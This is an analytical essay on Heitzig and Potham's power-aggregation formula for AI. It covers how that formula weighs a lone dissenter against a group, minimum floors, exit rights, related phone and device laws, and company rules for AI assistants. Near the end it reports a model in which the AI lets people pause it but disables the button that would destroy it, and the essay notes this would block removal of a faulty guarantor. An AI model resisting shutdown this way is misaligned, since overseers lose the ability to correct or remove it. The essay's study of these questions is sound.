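With $\xi = 1$, each person adds to the sum one divided by the number of outcomes they can secure. Someone with 8 outcomes adds 1/8, someone with 2 adds 1/2, and someone with only 1 adds 1. The sum therefore measures powerlessness, and the minus sign gives a smaller sum a higher score. Nobody can add less than zero, so giving more power to someone who already adds only 1/8 can reduce the sum by at most 1/8. Raising $\xi$ to 2 squares the three amounts to 1/64, 1/4 and 1, and most of the sum then comes from the person with the least power.

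Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms, three of which matter most for a dissenter. Individualism makes $P$ depend only on the power of individual people. Anonymity makes it depend on how many people have each amount of power, regardless of who they are, so a dissenter counts as much as an elder. Under limited trade-off, some losses to one person are so large that no gain to one other, equally powerful person can make up for them. This excludes formulas in which a person's contribution grows without limit as she becomes more powerful, because a large enough gain to one person could then justify any loss to another. Heitzig and Potham show that they get the same formula if they replace this axiom with one under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score.

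Anonymity can also hurt dissenters. Suppose one member has 1 bit and another has none. If the AI takes the first member's bit and gives the second member 2 bits, the score rises whatever the value of $\xi$, because one person still has nothing and the other now has 2 bits instead of 1. An AI that follows the formula could therefore take a dissenter's last choice to help a loyal member who had none. An individual floor would forbid this, because the dissenter has a claim to her own minimum.

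The AI estimates $P$ for today and for later moments and combines the values into a long-term score. The near future counts for more in this score, and periods of low power and uncertain prospects count against a plan. The AI maximises the score only softly, choosing actions at random but favouring those with higher scores. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because the AI's model may be wrong and because their count will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which full maximisation might destroy.

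The AI combines power across people at each moment before combining it over time, and this order affects dissenters too. Because $P$ doesn't depend on which member has how much power, a group in which the same woman has nothing every year scores the same as one in which members take turns having nothing. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the reverse order, which first combines each person's power over her lifetime. With $\xi$ at 2 and the settings for time and uncertainty at 1, taking turns then scores better. The reverse order would suit a permanent dissenter better, but they chose to combine across people first, mostly for practical reasons.

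### Taking someone's last bit

A consequence of the formula, which Heitzig and Potham call Corollary 4.1, concerns a person who has only 1 bit left. Suppose she and $k$ others have 1 bit each, and the AI could take her bit to help the others. Before the change, each of them adds $2^{-\xi}$ to the sum, which comes to $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$. Afterwards she adds $2^0 = 1$ on her own, and the others still add slightly more than zero, however powerful they have become. The new sum is therefore above 1. If the old sum was 1 or less, the change must lower the score. This is the case when

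$$(k+1)\,2^{-\xi} \le 1, \quad\text{or}\quad k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

As long as $k$ stays within this limit, no gain to the others can make up for her loss. To protect her against $k$ others, a designer needs a $\xi$ of at least $\log_2(k+1)$. This minimum is 1 for one other person, about 10 for 1,000 others and about 26.6 for 100 million.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last binary choice. This prevents a gain to any one other person from outweighing her loss, but gains to two others can be enough. If two others rise from 1 bit of power to 3 while she falls from 1 to zero, the sum the AI minimises drops from 1.5 to 1.25, so the AI would favour the change. Their experiment at this setting involved a robot and only one human, so it did not test how the AI would weigh people against one another.

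The protection is stronger when the others already have a lot of power. At $\xi = 2$, gains to four others who start with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss of her last bit, but it takes gains to 49 others if they start with 3 bits each.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest, in a footnote, that $P$ could include the power of every possible group of people as well as that of individuals. This would fix an odd result in the community of five, where Plan B raises what the community can do together from 3 bits to 5 but leaves $P$ no higher than it is today, because each member stays at 2.

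However, counting groups would make it much harder to protect a dissenter. Twenty other members can form 1,048,575 groups that leave her out, including groups of one. If every group had 1 bit of power and counted as much as a person, protecting her last bit against gains to all these groups would need a $\xi$ of 20, compared with 4.4 for twenty individuals. This follows from the corollary, though Heitzig and Potham do not work it out.

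### How many people it takes to outweigh a dissenter

Plan A gives each of the $n$ members who agree 3 bits and the dissenter none, while Plan B gives everyone 2. The sum is $n\,8^{-\xi} + 1$ under Plan A and $(n+1)\,4^{-\xi}$ under Plan B. Plan A has the smaller sum, and so the higher score, when

$$n > \frac{4^{\xi}-1}{1-2^{-\xi}},$$

which simplifies to $n > 4^{\xi} + 2^{\xi}$. The next table also shows what happens if the others gain only a hundredth of a bit each, which is about 0.7 per cent more outcomes.

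| Inequality aversion $\xi$ | Plan A wins if the others number more than | If each of them gains only 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 434 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,089 |
| 3 | 72 | 3,061 |

In the community of five, the formula ranks Plan B higher at all three settings, whereas a plain sum of everyone's bits favours Plan A. But at any fixed $\xi$, a large enough group outweighs the dissenter, even if each member's gain is barely noticeable. The limited trade-off axiom does not prevent this, because it compares her with only one other person. The formula therefore gives her power a strong weight but does not guarantee her a minimum.

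Soft maximisation weakens the protection further. At $\xi = 1$, the sums for the community of five are 1.5 under Plan A and 1.25 under Plan B. Suppose each plan fixes everyone's power permanently, the settings for time and uncertainty are 1, and the AI maximises as softly as it did in the 2025 experiment. It would then choose Plan B about two and a half times as often as Plan A, so the dissenter would still lose everything about 29 per cent of the time. At $\xi = 2$ the risk falls to about one in 450. Making the AI maximise less softly also reduces the risk, but makes the AI more likely to exploit errors in its estimates.

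### Putting the worst-off first

A designer could choose a very high $\xi$. A value of 26.6 would protect one person's last bit against gains to 100 million others who start with 1 bit. But the AI would also let 100 million people fall from 10 bits to 3, or from 1,024 outcomes to 8, to raise one person from 1 bit to 1.01. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and they defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. That idea supports protecting a person's last bit, but it hardly justifies such a large sacrifice to give someone another hundredth of a bit.

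As $\xi$ grows, the formula approaches a rule called leximin, which picks the plan whose worst-off person has more power. If the worst-off people are level, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. Leximin picks Plan B in a group of any size, because the worst-off member has 2 bits under Plan B and none under Plan A. The drawback is that any gain to the worst-off person, however small, takes priority over any gain to everyone else.

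Many people want to avoid two extremes: letting small benefits to many outweigh severe harm to one person, and letting a tiny benefit to one person outweigh large benefits to many. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and Scanlon thinks we should do it however many millions are watching. But few would deny a whole country better hospitals to give Jones a slightly softer pillow. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports that a majority of participants rejected both extremes when asked both kinds of question.

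Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) showed in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* that a rule must give the worst-off person full priority if it never lets tiny gains to many well-off people justify a much larger loss to that person. The proof assumes replication invariance, which means that if one plan is at least as good as another for a society, it is also at least as good for several identical copies of that society combined.

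An example from Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne's *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* shows how the problem arises. Of 500 people, 100 have nothing and 400 have 200 units each of some benefit. Suppose it is an improvement if one of the poor gains 3 units and each of the rich loses 1. After a hundred such changes, one for each poor person, each of the poor has 3 units and each of the rich has 100. Now divide everyone into a hundred groups of five, with one poor person in each. In every group, one person has gained 3 units and four people have lost 100 each, which hardly looks like an improvement.

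An AI that serves a hundred communities, each with one dissenter, might approve each dissenter's request because it takes almost nothing from the other members, and later find that the requests together have taken half of what those members had.

One solution is to give the worst-off more priority as the population grows. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on. The worst-off person then has more weight than all the others together, so the rule selects Plan B in a group of any size. But this rule violates replication invariance. For two people, it ranks 3 and 10 units above 5 each, but if two such pairs merge, it ranks 5 each above 3, 3, 10 and 10. Setting $\xi$ by population size would have a similar effect, and a dissenter's protection would then depend on whether the programmer counted her village or her whole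 country.

Another solution is to compare individual complaints. Under Plan A, the dissenter could complain of getting 2 bits less than under Plan B. Under Plan B, each of the others could complain of getting 1 bit less than under Plan A. Her complaint is the largest, so Plan B is preferred regardless of how many others there are. This approach, which comes from Scanlon and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, also lets a large gain to one person outweigh a tiny loss to someone worse off.

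A rule that protects one member against gains to many others can rank options in a circle. Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example with three people, in which a unit matters less to those who already have many. An allocation of 1, 1 and 15 units beats 1, 0 and 17, which beats 0, 0 and 25, which in turn beats 1, 1 and 15. Whichever of the three an AI chose, another would rank above it. The AI would need a further rule to settle the choice, and whoever wrote that rule would decide how much the dissenter keeps.

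A rule may let large gains to a fixed number of people, such as 1,000, outweigh a small loss to one person. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) proves that such a rule cannot also guarantee that a large gain to one poor person outweighs tiny losses to any number of rich people. A rule that instead requires large gains to a fixed share of the population, such as 90 per cent, before they outweigh that loss can give this guarantee, but it too must give up replication invariance.

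Sakamoto also warns that a society that makes large sacrifices for one person's small gain cannot be stable, because the majority can ostracise that person. A dissenter is in greater danger because the others may already want to be rid of her. If the community's AI protects only members, expelling her would also end her protection.

### A hard minimum and the idea of enough

Under a hard minimum, the AI first discards every plan that leaves any member below, say, 2 bits, then chooses among the rest by whatever score the group prefers. The minimum applies without weighing the dissenter against the others, so Plan A drops out however large the group is. Once everyone has the minimum, the AI can pursue large gains for the majority, which leximin might forbid, but it still cannot push one member below the minimum to help another.

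But there may be no plan that gives everyone the minimum. Heitzig and Potham raise the same problem for constraints on their long-term score, such as forbidding it to fall below its starting value. Suppose the only nurse in a remote community wants to leave, and a disabled man cannot get out of bed without her. If she leaves, he falls below the minimum until someone replaces her, but if the community makes her stay, she may fall below it herself.

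The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed a similar shortage in a 1987 essay. Ten people each need five units of something to survive, but only forty units are available. If the units are shared equally, all ten people die, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Frankfurt argued that it matters morally that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. This view, known as sufficientarianism, seems right about this case.

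But it is a poor model for shortages of power, because half the minimum is still worth having. An AI that tried to bring as many members as possible up to 2 bits would help two loyal members with 1 bit each before a dissenter with none, if helping the two took as much effort as helping the one. When the AI can't give everyone the minimum, it would do better to start with those who have least. Leximin's drawbacks would then arise only below the minimum.

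Roger Crisp (2003) proposed that people have priority only while they are badly off enough to call for an impartial observer's compassion. He made an exception for trivial benefits, which seems sensible here too. A community should not have to give up a clinic to raise someone from 1.99 bits to 2. But leaders could abuse the exception by taking power from a dissenter a hundredth of a bit at a time. Two hundred such losses would total 2 bits, so the AI would have to judge her losses together.

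Critics of sufficientarianism object that it ignores inequality among people who have enough. This objection is serious for dissenters, because an elder with 20 bits may be able to threaten a member who has 2. Fleurbaey and colleagues also prove that a threshold doesn't remove the conflict they describe, even if the worst-off get priority only when they are below one level and the best-off are above a higher one.

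A minimum also has to allow for bad luck, since no AI can prevent every illness or storm. If the designers require only that 99 per cent of members have the minimum at any time, ten members of a community of 1,000 may fall below it. The AI could then choose which ten, and it might gain most by choosing the ones who object. Limiting the risk for each member separately would prevent this.

### Where the floor should lie

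A designer could set the floor on a member's power at a fixed number of bits, at the power she has today, at what she would have without the AI, or at what she would have outside the group. The table applies these four options to three invented people.

| Floor, in bits | A wife whose husband confines her | A member who has come to rely on the AI | An elder who controls the others' savings |
|---|---|---|---|
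| Fixed number | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power today | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Power without the AI | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Power outside the group | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Using today's level prevents the AI from making anybody worse off, but it also preserves every existing injustice. The elder can keep his control of other people's money, and the wife has no claim to anything. If Sam alone can sign for the joint account, the AI could not give Ruth her half back, because that would cut Sam's power from 5 bits to 2.

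It also matters whether the baseline for a member's power changes over time. If it rises whenever she gains something, the AI has a reason not to lend her a car that the group may need back, because returning it would put her below the baseline. If it stays where it was on the first day, a member who was five then will still be guaranteed only a five-year-old's power when she is twenty.

Heitzig and Potham describe a rule of this kind for an AI that assists a particular person or organisation. The AI would have to prevent aggregate human power from falling below its current level in the long run. This rule would not protect a dissenter in a large group. Plan A meets the condition if it raises the score for the group as a whole, even though she loses everything.

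If the baseline is life without the AI, the system is responsible only for what it changes. Yang and colleagues make a similar comparison between a trained assistant and a reference assistant, with the user and the bystander following the same policies in both cases. That works for a short run on a grid, but after ten years with an AI, nobody knows how people would have lived without it. The nearest bank, for example, may have closed because everyone used the AI instead.

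"Without the AI" could also mean either that the AI never arrived or that it disappears tonight. A member who has forgotten how to manage her own affairs since the AI arrived might have 2 bits of power in the first case but only 1 in the second. On either reading, the wife gets no protection if her husband confined her before the AI arrived.

A rule that no member may have less power inside the group than she could have by leaving fits the case for exit rights. It would help the wife a good deal. But a group could weaken a member's protection by keeping her uneducated or cutting her off from outsiders, and the rule protects a skilled engineer more than a laundry worker. It might give no protection at all to a citizen whom no other country will admit.

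A fixed number is the best of the four because nobody can lower it by treating a member badly, but it is still a crude measure. Two bits may be worth much less to a member once everyone else has 30 and can outbid her for a house. The number also depends on how finely the programmer divides up people's goals, since a choice among four kinds of breakfast already counts as 2 bits. And if most members have 8 bits, the AI could take 6 from each of them without breaking the rule.

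Guaranteeing each member the higher of the fixed number and their level outside the group would remove some of these faults. The wife would be guaranteed 3 bits, and the member who relies on the AI 2, even though she has only 1 outside. The elder would be guaranteed the 5 bits he could secure by leaving, so the AI could return the savings he controls to their owners as long as he kept at least 5 bits.

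## What the guarantee must contain and who can enforce it

A member can meet all these floors and still be unable to leave. Suppose Leah belongs to a farming community where she can have any one of 16 comfortable lives, such as a beekeeper's or a teacher's, but she has no papers, no money of her own and no way out. Her 16 outcomes come to 4 bits, twice the fixed minimum of 2. If she could secure 8 outcomes outside, her floor would rise to 3 bits, and she would still meet it.

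The score also hardly changes when the exit closes. With leaving as a seventeenth outcome, Leah would have 4.09 bits, so losing it lowers her score by 0.09. In general, someone who loses one of $n$ outcomes she can reach with certainty loses $\log_2 \frac{n}{n-1}$ bits, which is 0.42 for a person with four outcomes. The more pleasant options a member has inside, the less her score falls when she can't leave.

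A programmer could list every possible life outside as a separate outcome. With 16 of these, Leah would have 5 bits with an exit and 4 without, which is a larger loss, but she would still pass. Giving extra weight to leaving doesn't help either, because an outcome she can't reach doesn't change her total.

### Counting options and naming them

Economists argued about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu looked for a way to rank menus by the freedom they offer, whatever the chooser prefers. They started from three principles:

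- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The only rule that satisfies all three principles is to rank menus by their number of options. With four options, a, b, c and d, a menu of a alone ranks equally with a menu of b alone, so by the third principle a and c together rank equally with b and c. By the same reasoning, b and c rank equally with b and d. Any two pairs therefore rank equally, and the argument extends to longer menus.

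Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend the rule, and they doubted the third principle. Someone who can travel only by train has no more choice than someone who can travel only in a blue car, but if both are also offered a red car, the train passenger seems to gain more. Amartya Sen rejected the first principle. He argued that three dreadful options do not give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones, and that nobody can judge her freedom without considering what she has reason to value.

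Heitzig and Potham favor counting. Under one of their axioms, neutrality, a person's power depends on how many goals she can reach and how reliably, but not on which goals they are. This protects members whose wishes the group condemns. But Leah's 16 lives are like the red and blue cars, because she would live all of them under the same elders.

Martha Nussbaum, by contrast, lists ten central capabilities and argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each, and that more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Several items include parts of exit, though exit itself is not on the list. Bodily integrity covers moving freely from place to place, practical reason covers planning one's own life, and control over one's environment covers owning property and looking for work on equal terms. Leah's community fails her by this standard, and offering her more beehives would not change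 that.

Heitzig and Potham object, in a footnote about London and Heidari's proposal for AI, that such lists are hard to compile and that the AI would need a deep understanding of what the items mean. This is a fair objection to a full account of human flourishing, but a guarantee of exit needs a much shorter list, and their own method needs a list of goals too. Sen never endorsed a fixed list, because he thought the public should debate what belongs on it. Members could debate the details of a protected exit in the same way, but if a majority could vote to remove it, dissenters would have no guarantee.

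Counting and naming can work together. An AI could discard every plan that doesn't give each member $h$ both

$$I_h \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad C_h^{\text{exit}} \ge 0.9,$$

where $C_h^{\text{exit}}$ is her chance of getting out and settling elsewhere, discounted for delay. Leah passes the first test and fails the second. The figure of 0.9 is only an example, but it is stricter than it looks. If leaving depends on five separate things and each works nine times out of ten, she succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. Each would have to work about 98 per cent of the time to reach 0.9.

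### What a protected exit would name

The guarantee must contain five things: private communication, documents, a portable share of resources, information, and a place to go. The list draws on the debate about exit, and no government or AI developer appears to have adopted all of it.

Private communication has to come first, because a member who must go through the group to get anything else reveals that she plans to leave. She needs a phone or an AI assistant that the group can't monitor and that doesn't appear on the group's bill. An outside body, such as a registry or bank, could keep copies of her documents so that she can collect them without asking an elder.

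The portable share has to be an amount that leaders can't reduce once they learn who is leaving. It could be six months' living costs for anyone who leaves, whatever their reason, in addition to savings in their own name. Members have to receive information before they ask for it, since Meliha would not have known to ask.

A group can give a departing member her birth certificate, but it can't ensure that she has somewhere to go, because it can't make anyone in the next town rent her a room. Part of the guarantee therefore has to bind outsiders. For most citizens who want to leave their country, no other country is yet obliged to admit them.

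### Laws on phones, devices and cars

Some American laws already address the need people may have to leave a technology they share. Legislators wrote them for victims of domestic abuse who share phones, household devices or cars, not for dissenters who share an AI system.

The U.S. Congress' *Safe Connections Act of 2022* (2022) gives a phone company two business days after a complete request to separate a survivor's line from a plan she shares with her abuser. The company may not charge a fee, require the account holder's approval or refuse because the account has overdue payments. Tech Brew (2023) reported that carriers typically charged up to $300 for leaving a plan early. The survivor must provide evidence, such as a police report or a social worker's signed statement, but her abuser need not have been convicted.

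EPIC's *FCC Implements Safe Connections Act to Support Survivors of Domestic Violence* (2023) reports that the rules also keep calls to abuse hotlines off the bill and require the police to get a court order to see a separation request. AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) states that the account holder gets an alert when the line separates, but not before.

Carriers have had to comply since 15 July 2024 (FCC, *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Compliance Date of July 15, 2024*, 2024). *Disconnecting from Danger*, by the Utah broadcaster KSL, examined six carriers and found that only Xfinity consistently gave correct information. Kristen Keener had a five-page protective order, but T-Mobile's online form accepted only one megabyte, enough for a photo of one page. She got her separate account a week after contacting reporters. Verizon told KSL it had handled more than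 1,000 requests.

The Act also offers survivors in financial hardship up to six months of cheaper phone service. The FCC's *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Emergency Lifeline Support For Survivors Report* (2025) records 5,429 applications by December 2025. Of these, 2,469 qualified under the ordinary low-income rules. Only 17 of the other 2,960 qualified under the Act's own rules, and two people enrolled. The vast majority had not sent papers showing that they had requested a line separation. These figures cover the discount, not line separations, but they suggest that a benefit reaches few people when it depends on paperwork from another procedure.

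Most dissenters would not qualify for a separation under the Act. An applicant must be at least 18 and have evidence of abuse or a similar crime, so a student whose parents only read her phone bill and disapprove of her friends would not qualify. The Act also excludes business contracts, so it probably would not cover a community that gives its members phones through its own company.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) comes closer to covering a shared assistant. It applies to internet-connected devices and the accounts linked to them, and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. Within two business days, the company that manages the account must cut off an abuser's access without telling him, or explain to the survivor how to reset the device to its factory settings.

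She has to prove both the abuse and her exclusive right to possess or control the device. That works for a smart lock on a house that a court has given her, but not for an assistant that 200 people share, because no single member controls it. Resetting a speaker in her room also wouldn't delete the group's copy of her data.

New York and California have similar laws on cars, in force since May and July 2025 according to the law firm Barack Ferrazzano. Carmakers there have two business days to cut an abuser's remote access. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2024) worried that this was too slow for someone who needs the car to escape. California therefore also required that, from July 2026, cars have a built-in way to switch off location access.

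A few weeks before that deadline, a new bill proposed to move it to 2031, as Davis Vanguard's *Cabaldon Bill Draws Fire* (2026) reported. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, said that some existing vehicles could not get the function through a software update alone. Consumer advocates called the delay dangerous. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to SlashGear's *Tracking Laws Could See Automakers Fully Stop Sales In California*. The difficulty of adding the function to existing vehicles is a good reason for AI developers to build in a way to leave before communities come to depend on their systems.

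### Company rules for AI assistants

Teenagers can end ChatGPT's parental controls themselves. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) explains that parents can link their account to that of a child aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then switch off features, block use at certain hours and receive a warning if trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm, but can't read the conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, OpenAI notifies the parent, and both the controls and the warnings stop.

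A boy in a strict home can therefore end this form of control without giving a reason or proving anything, which is more than the phone law allows an adult. But he can't do it secretly, and a parent who owns the phone can take it away. Unlinking also ends warnings that might save his life. Axios stresses this loss of adult oversight, while the opposite worry is that parents have too much control. OpenAI could partly address both concerns by letting a teenager end the controls and choose another trusted adult to receive the warnings. Neither unlinking nor this change would help an adult whose community owns her account.

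Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers a relationship closer to the one between elders and members. It distinguishes operators, usually businesses that build a service on Claude, from the users who talk to Claude. Operators may limit what Claude does but may not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also refuse to manipulate users against their interests or to help with illegal acts against them, such as unlawful data collection.

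If a community's elders were the operator, a member who asked about renting a flat in town might learn only that the assistant could not discuss it. She would then know to ask elsewhere, but this would help only if she had someone else to ask. She would have less protection if her husband were using Claude to plan how to keep her at home. Claude should still consider the harm to her, but the constitution's list of protections is for users, and she would not be the user. She also probably could not enforce the constitution in court, because it describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave.

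### People who owe something when they leave

An unlimited right to leave would let people escape everything they owe. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick raised several such cases without settling them: people whose community paid for their education in return for a promise to work there, people with family obligations, and people who leave after committing an offence.

Suppose two parents are leaving for different towns and each wants to bring their six-year-old daughter. Their chances of leaving with her can't add up to more than 1. If each has an even chance, "leave with my daughter" counts as a quarter of a reliable option for each on the goal-based count. No guarantor could secure that option for both, so the guarantee can cover only each parent's own departure. A court has to decide where the girl lives, based on her interests.

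Leaving with children is harder when one parent stays, because the whole community may help that parent keep them. In *Weisberger v. Weisberger* (2017), a New York appeals court returned custody to a mother who had left Hasidic life. A lower court had given the father custody, relying heavily on a clause in the divorce agreement that promised the children a Hasidic upbringing. A community's AI could make such disputes more unequal, since it might hold years of both parents' messages while taking instructions from one side. A court could bar both parents from using those messages unless it orders otherwise.

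Shared debts could stop a member from leaving or ruin those who stay. Suppose ten members have jointly borrowed 100,000. If one leaves and takes no debt with her, the other nine owe about 11,100 each instead of 10,000. If five leave, the rest owe 20,000 each, so everyone has a reason to leave early. But if nobody may leave while in debt, the leaders can trap a member by borrowing in her name.

Under the Safe Connections Act, arrears on a shared phone account can't delay the separation of a survivor's line, and she pays for that line from the day she takes it over. On this model, a member could leave the group when she likes and still owe her 10,000 share of a group loan if she had agreed to it. She would repay it out of income above what she needs to live on, and creditors could not touch the money meant for her first months outside. Debts she never agreed to would stay with the group. Lenders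 would probably charge such communities more, which would disadvantage the members who stay.

A judge can fairly take away the passport of someone awaiting trial for assault if the defendant has had a hearing and the order ends with the case. Travel restrictions over tax debts are more open to abuse. The United States can deny or revoke the passport of a citizen with a seriously delinquent tax debt above a threshold, originally $50,000. In *Riener v. Bulgaria* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may restrict travel to collect tax. But it ruled against a ban of about nine years because officials had kept extending it without considering whether it still served a purpose.

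The proposed threshold of 0.9 would not have detected that ban. If an AI discounts each year of delay by 5 per cent and always expects the ban to end next year, it would score her ability to leave at 0.95. She would pass the test every year for nine years without crossing the border. A guarantee therefore needs a fixed limit on how long anyone can suspend it.

A government with a capable AI might also check every tax return and find an error in almost anyone's. It could then stop only its critics from leaving. Courts could look for this by comparing how often critics lose their passports with how often other people who owe similar amounts lose theirs. This is a conjecture, not a known case.

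### A body above all the communities

Nozick thought no single kind of community could suit everybody. He described a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, including ones with strict internal rules, while a minimal state protects them from force, theft and fraud. A central body might settle conflicts between communities and enforce a person's right to leave. He also wanted children to learn about the alternatives.

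Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines an archipelago where people who dislike every existing island can found another and run it as they please. A central government called UniGov stops the islands from harming one another, protects the right to leave and makes sure children know other islands exist.

To free a member from the most powerful island, UniGov has to be stronger than that island, and to withstand an alliance it may have to be stronger than all the islands together. That much power is a problem because its subjects can leave any island but can't leave UniGov. If it decides that Catholic schooling is a form of captivity, Catholics can't avoid the ruling by moving to another island. Nozick's state is permitted few tasks, but a force strong enough to perform them could take on others, which Kukathas also fears.

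Existing states already have most of this power, since stopping a commune from locking its gates takes only ordinary police. An exit guarantee would add information about who wants to leave. A body that helped everyone who wanted to leave a family, a church or a party would have a list of the country's dissenters, and an AI could keep that list up to date. The federal phone law and California's law on devices both require companies to dispose of a survivor's papers within 90 days, and a guarantor of exit should keep even less.

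It would also help to let guarantors release people but not hold them. Even this power can be abused, because, as the digital-rights group EFF warns, abusers lie and exploit services for survivors. The federal phone law lets an applicant have the other person's line removed from the plan, so a husband could cut off his wife by making a false statement.

Demanding more proof would keep out more liars, but also more people who need help. It is better to ask for proof only when a request removes someone else, because a member who takes herself off a shared system seldom harms anyone. OpenAI's unlink button already works this way.

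Enforcement need not depend on one body either. California's law on devices lets the injured person, the attorney general and various local prosecutors sue. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each device, and the injured person receives it if she brings the case. The federal phone law instead shields carriers from liability over how they comply, which leaves enforcement mostly to the FCC, the federal communications regulator. If three independent bodies would each fail a member one time in five, all three would fail her only once in 125. That joint failure is more likely if the same government appoints all three, because they are then less independent.

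Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, prefers many small AI systems to one powerful one. In the *6-Pack of Care*, a community's AI resembles a kami, the spirit of a particular place in Japanese tradition, which looks after that place and doesn't try to spread. The community can rewrite its AI's rules in plain language, so the AI can't hold the community to values it has given up. Having many local systems reduces the danger of a single body above everyone, but the community has to decide together to rewrite the rules. A member who has changed her mind alone therefore needs a way to leave the AI's care. An AI that looks after one village can't find her a room in the next, so the local systems would need an agreement to accept people who leave each other's communities.

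### Whether the group's AI can protect its leavers

Heitzig and Potham's results suggest that an AI built to protect human power would both help and hinder members who leave. They prove in a simple model that the AI would commit to a course of action in advance if it could, because people plan better when they know what it will do. One such commitment would be a promise to release any member's papers within an hour of her request.

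They also expect the AI to follow social norms that help most people reach their goals. If nearly everyone in a community relies on a norm against helping people who leave, the AI might follow that norm too.

The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation, in case an order was a mistake. In the paper's example, people give the wrong order one time in ten, goals lose 1 per cent of their value with each step of delay, and the AI asks for every order twice. That is sensible for someone selling a house, but it could expose a woman whose brother checks her messages every evening, because he might find the second message.

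The elders could not easily switch the AI off to stop it from helping her. In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end the help they rely on. But this would also prevent members from getting rid of a guarantor that had gone wrong.

Errors in the AI's model of the world could defeat the guarantee even if the AI's goals don't change. Heitzig and Potham call one such danger "wishful thinking". If the AI estimates a member's chance of getting out at 95 per cent when it is really 50, she passes the test and nobody investigates further.

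Predictions can also be self-fulfilling, a problem Heitzig and Potham mention in general terms. An AI that predicts nobody will leave may stop setting money aside for leavers. If nobody can then afford to go, nobody will leave, and the prediction will look correct.

An AI that is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose that 10 people in a community of 1,000 can't leave, and that the AI detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, which is about 50 people. If officials visit after every alarm, most of the families they visit will have done nothing wrong. A member who can ask for help herself doesn't depend on the AI's guess, although a child or a severely disabled adult still needs somebody to check on them.

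Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make an AI assume it might at some point start acting at random, or even start reducing people's power. This would suit a guarantor well, because the AI would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it. In a community, it might keep members' papers with an outside registry and their savings in accounts it doesn't control. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the effect.

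Giving the member a second assistant that answers only to them would be another safeguard, and a better one than asking the group's AI to serve both sides. But if both assistants come from the same company, they may make the same mistakes. A developer that supplied thousands of communities could also open or close all their exits with one update, which would put it in a position like UniGov's. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. That could matter a good deal if the training works, but Anthropic itself trains the model that is supposed to restrain it.

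The group's AI should therefore be unable to block an exit, but members who want to leave should have other protection too. The law should require developers to build exit rights into their products, and several bodies should be able to enforce it without a central list of leavers. This is less elegant than relying on a single guarantor, but much harder for any one party to abuse.

### Groups that reject the guarantee

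Elders who believe that leaving leads to damnation will not see this guarantee as neutral, because it makes a member's own decision final even when everyone she knows thinks she is destroying herself. This is a liberal principle, and its defenders should admit that they would be imposing it.

But they would be imposing much less than a liberal way of life. The group could keep its marriage rules, its dress code and its all-male council, and nobody in it would have to value autonomy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal states should tolerate some hierarchical societies that don't give all religions equal freedom. He still thought it essential that such societies let people emigrate and help them do so.

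Some parts of the guarantee intrude on a community more than others. Keeping copies of birth certificates in a town registry hardly affects how the community lives. A portable share conflicts with common ownership, although a public fund for leavers would avoid the conflict. Giving children outside information intrudes the most because it changes their upbringing, but it is also what someone like Meliha needs most. A group that the state has mistreated might more readily accept such information from a body run by other minorities than from the ministry that once took its children away.

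A developer could avoid some of the argument by requiring groups that use its product to let members leave, since a group that dislikes the terms can do without the product. But elders determined to keep their members can run a freely available model on their own computers and remove its protections. Terms of use would mostly bind communities that were already willing to let people leave, so members of other communities would still need a law and someone to enforce it.

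A government that runs its own AI has no such law above it that anyone can reliably enforce. Other countries can condemn it or refuse to sell it chips, but they can't force it to issue passports. They can promise dissenters a place to live, but that would complete the guarantee only for those who manage to get out.
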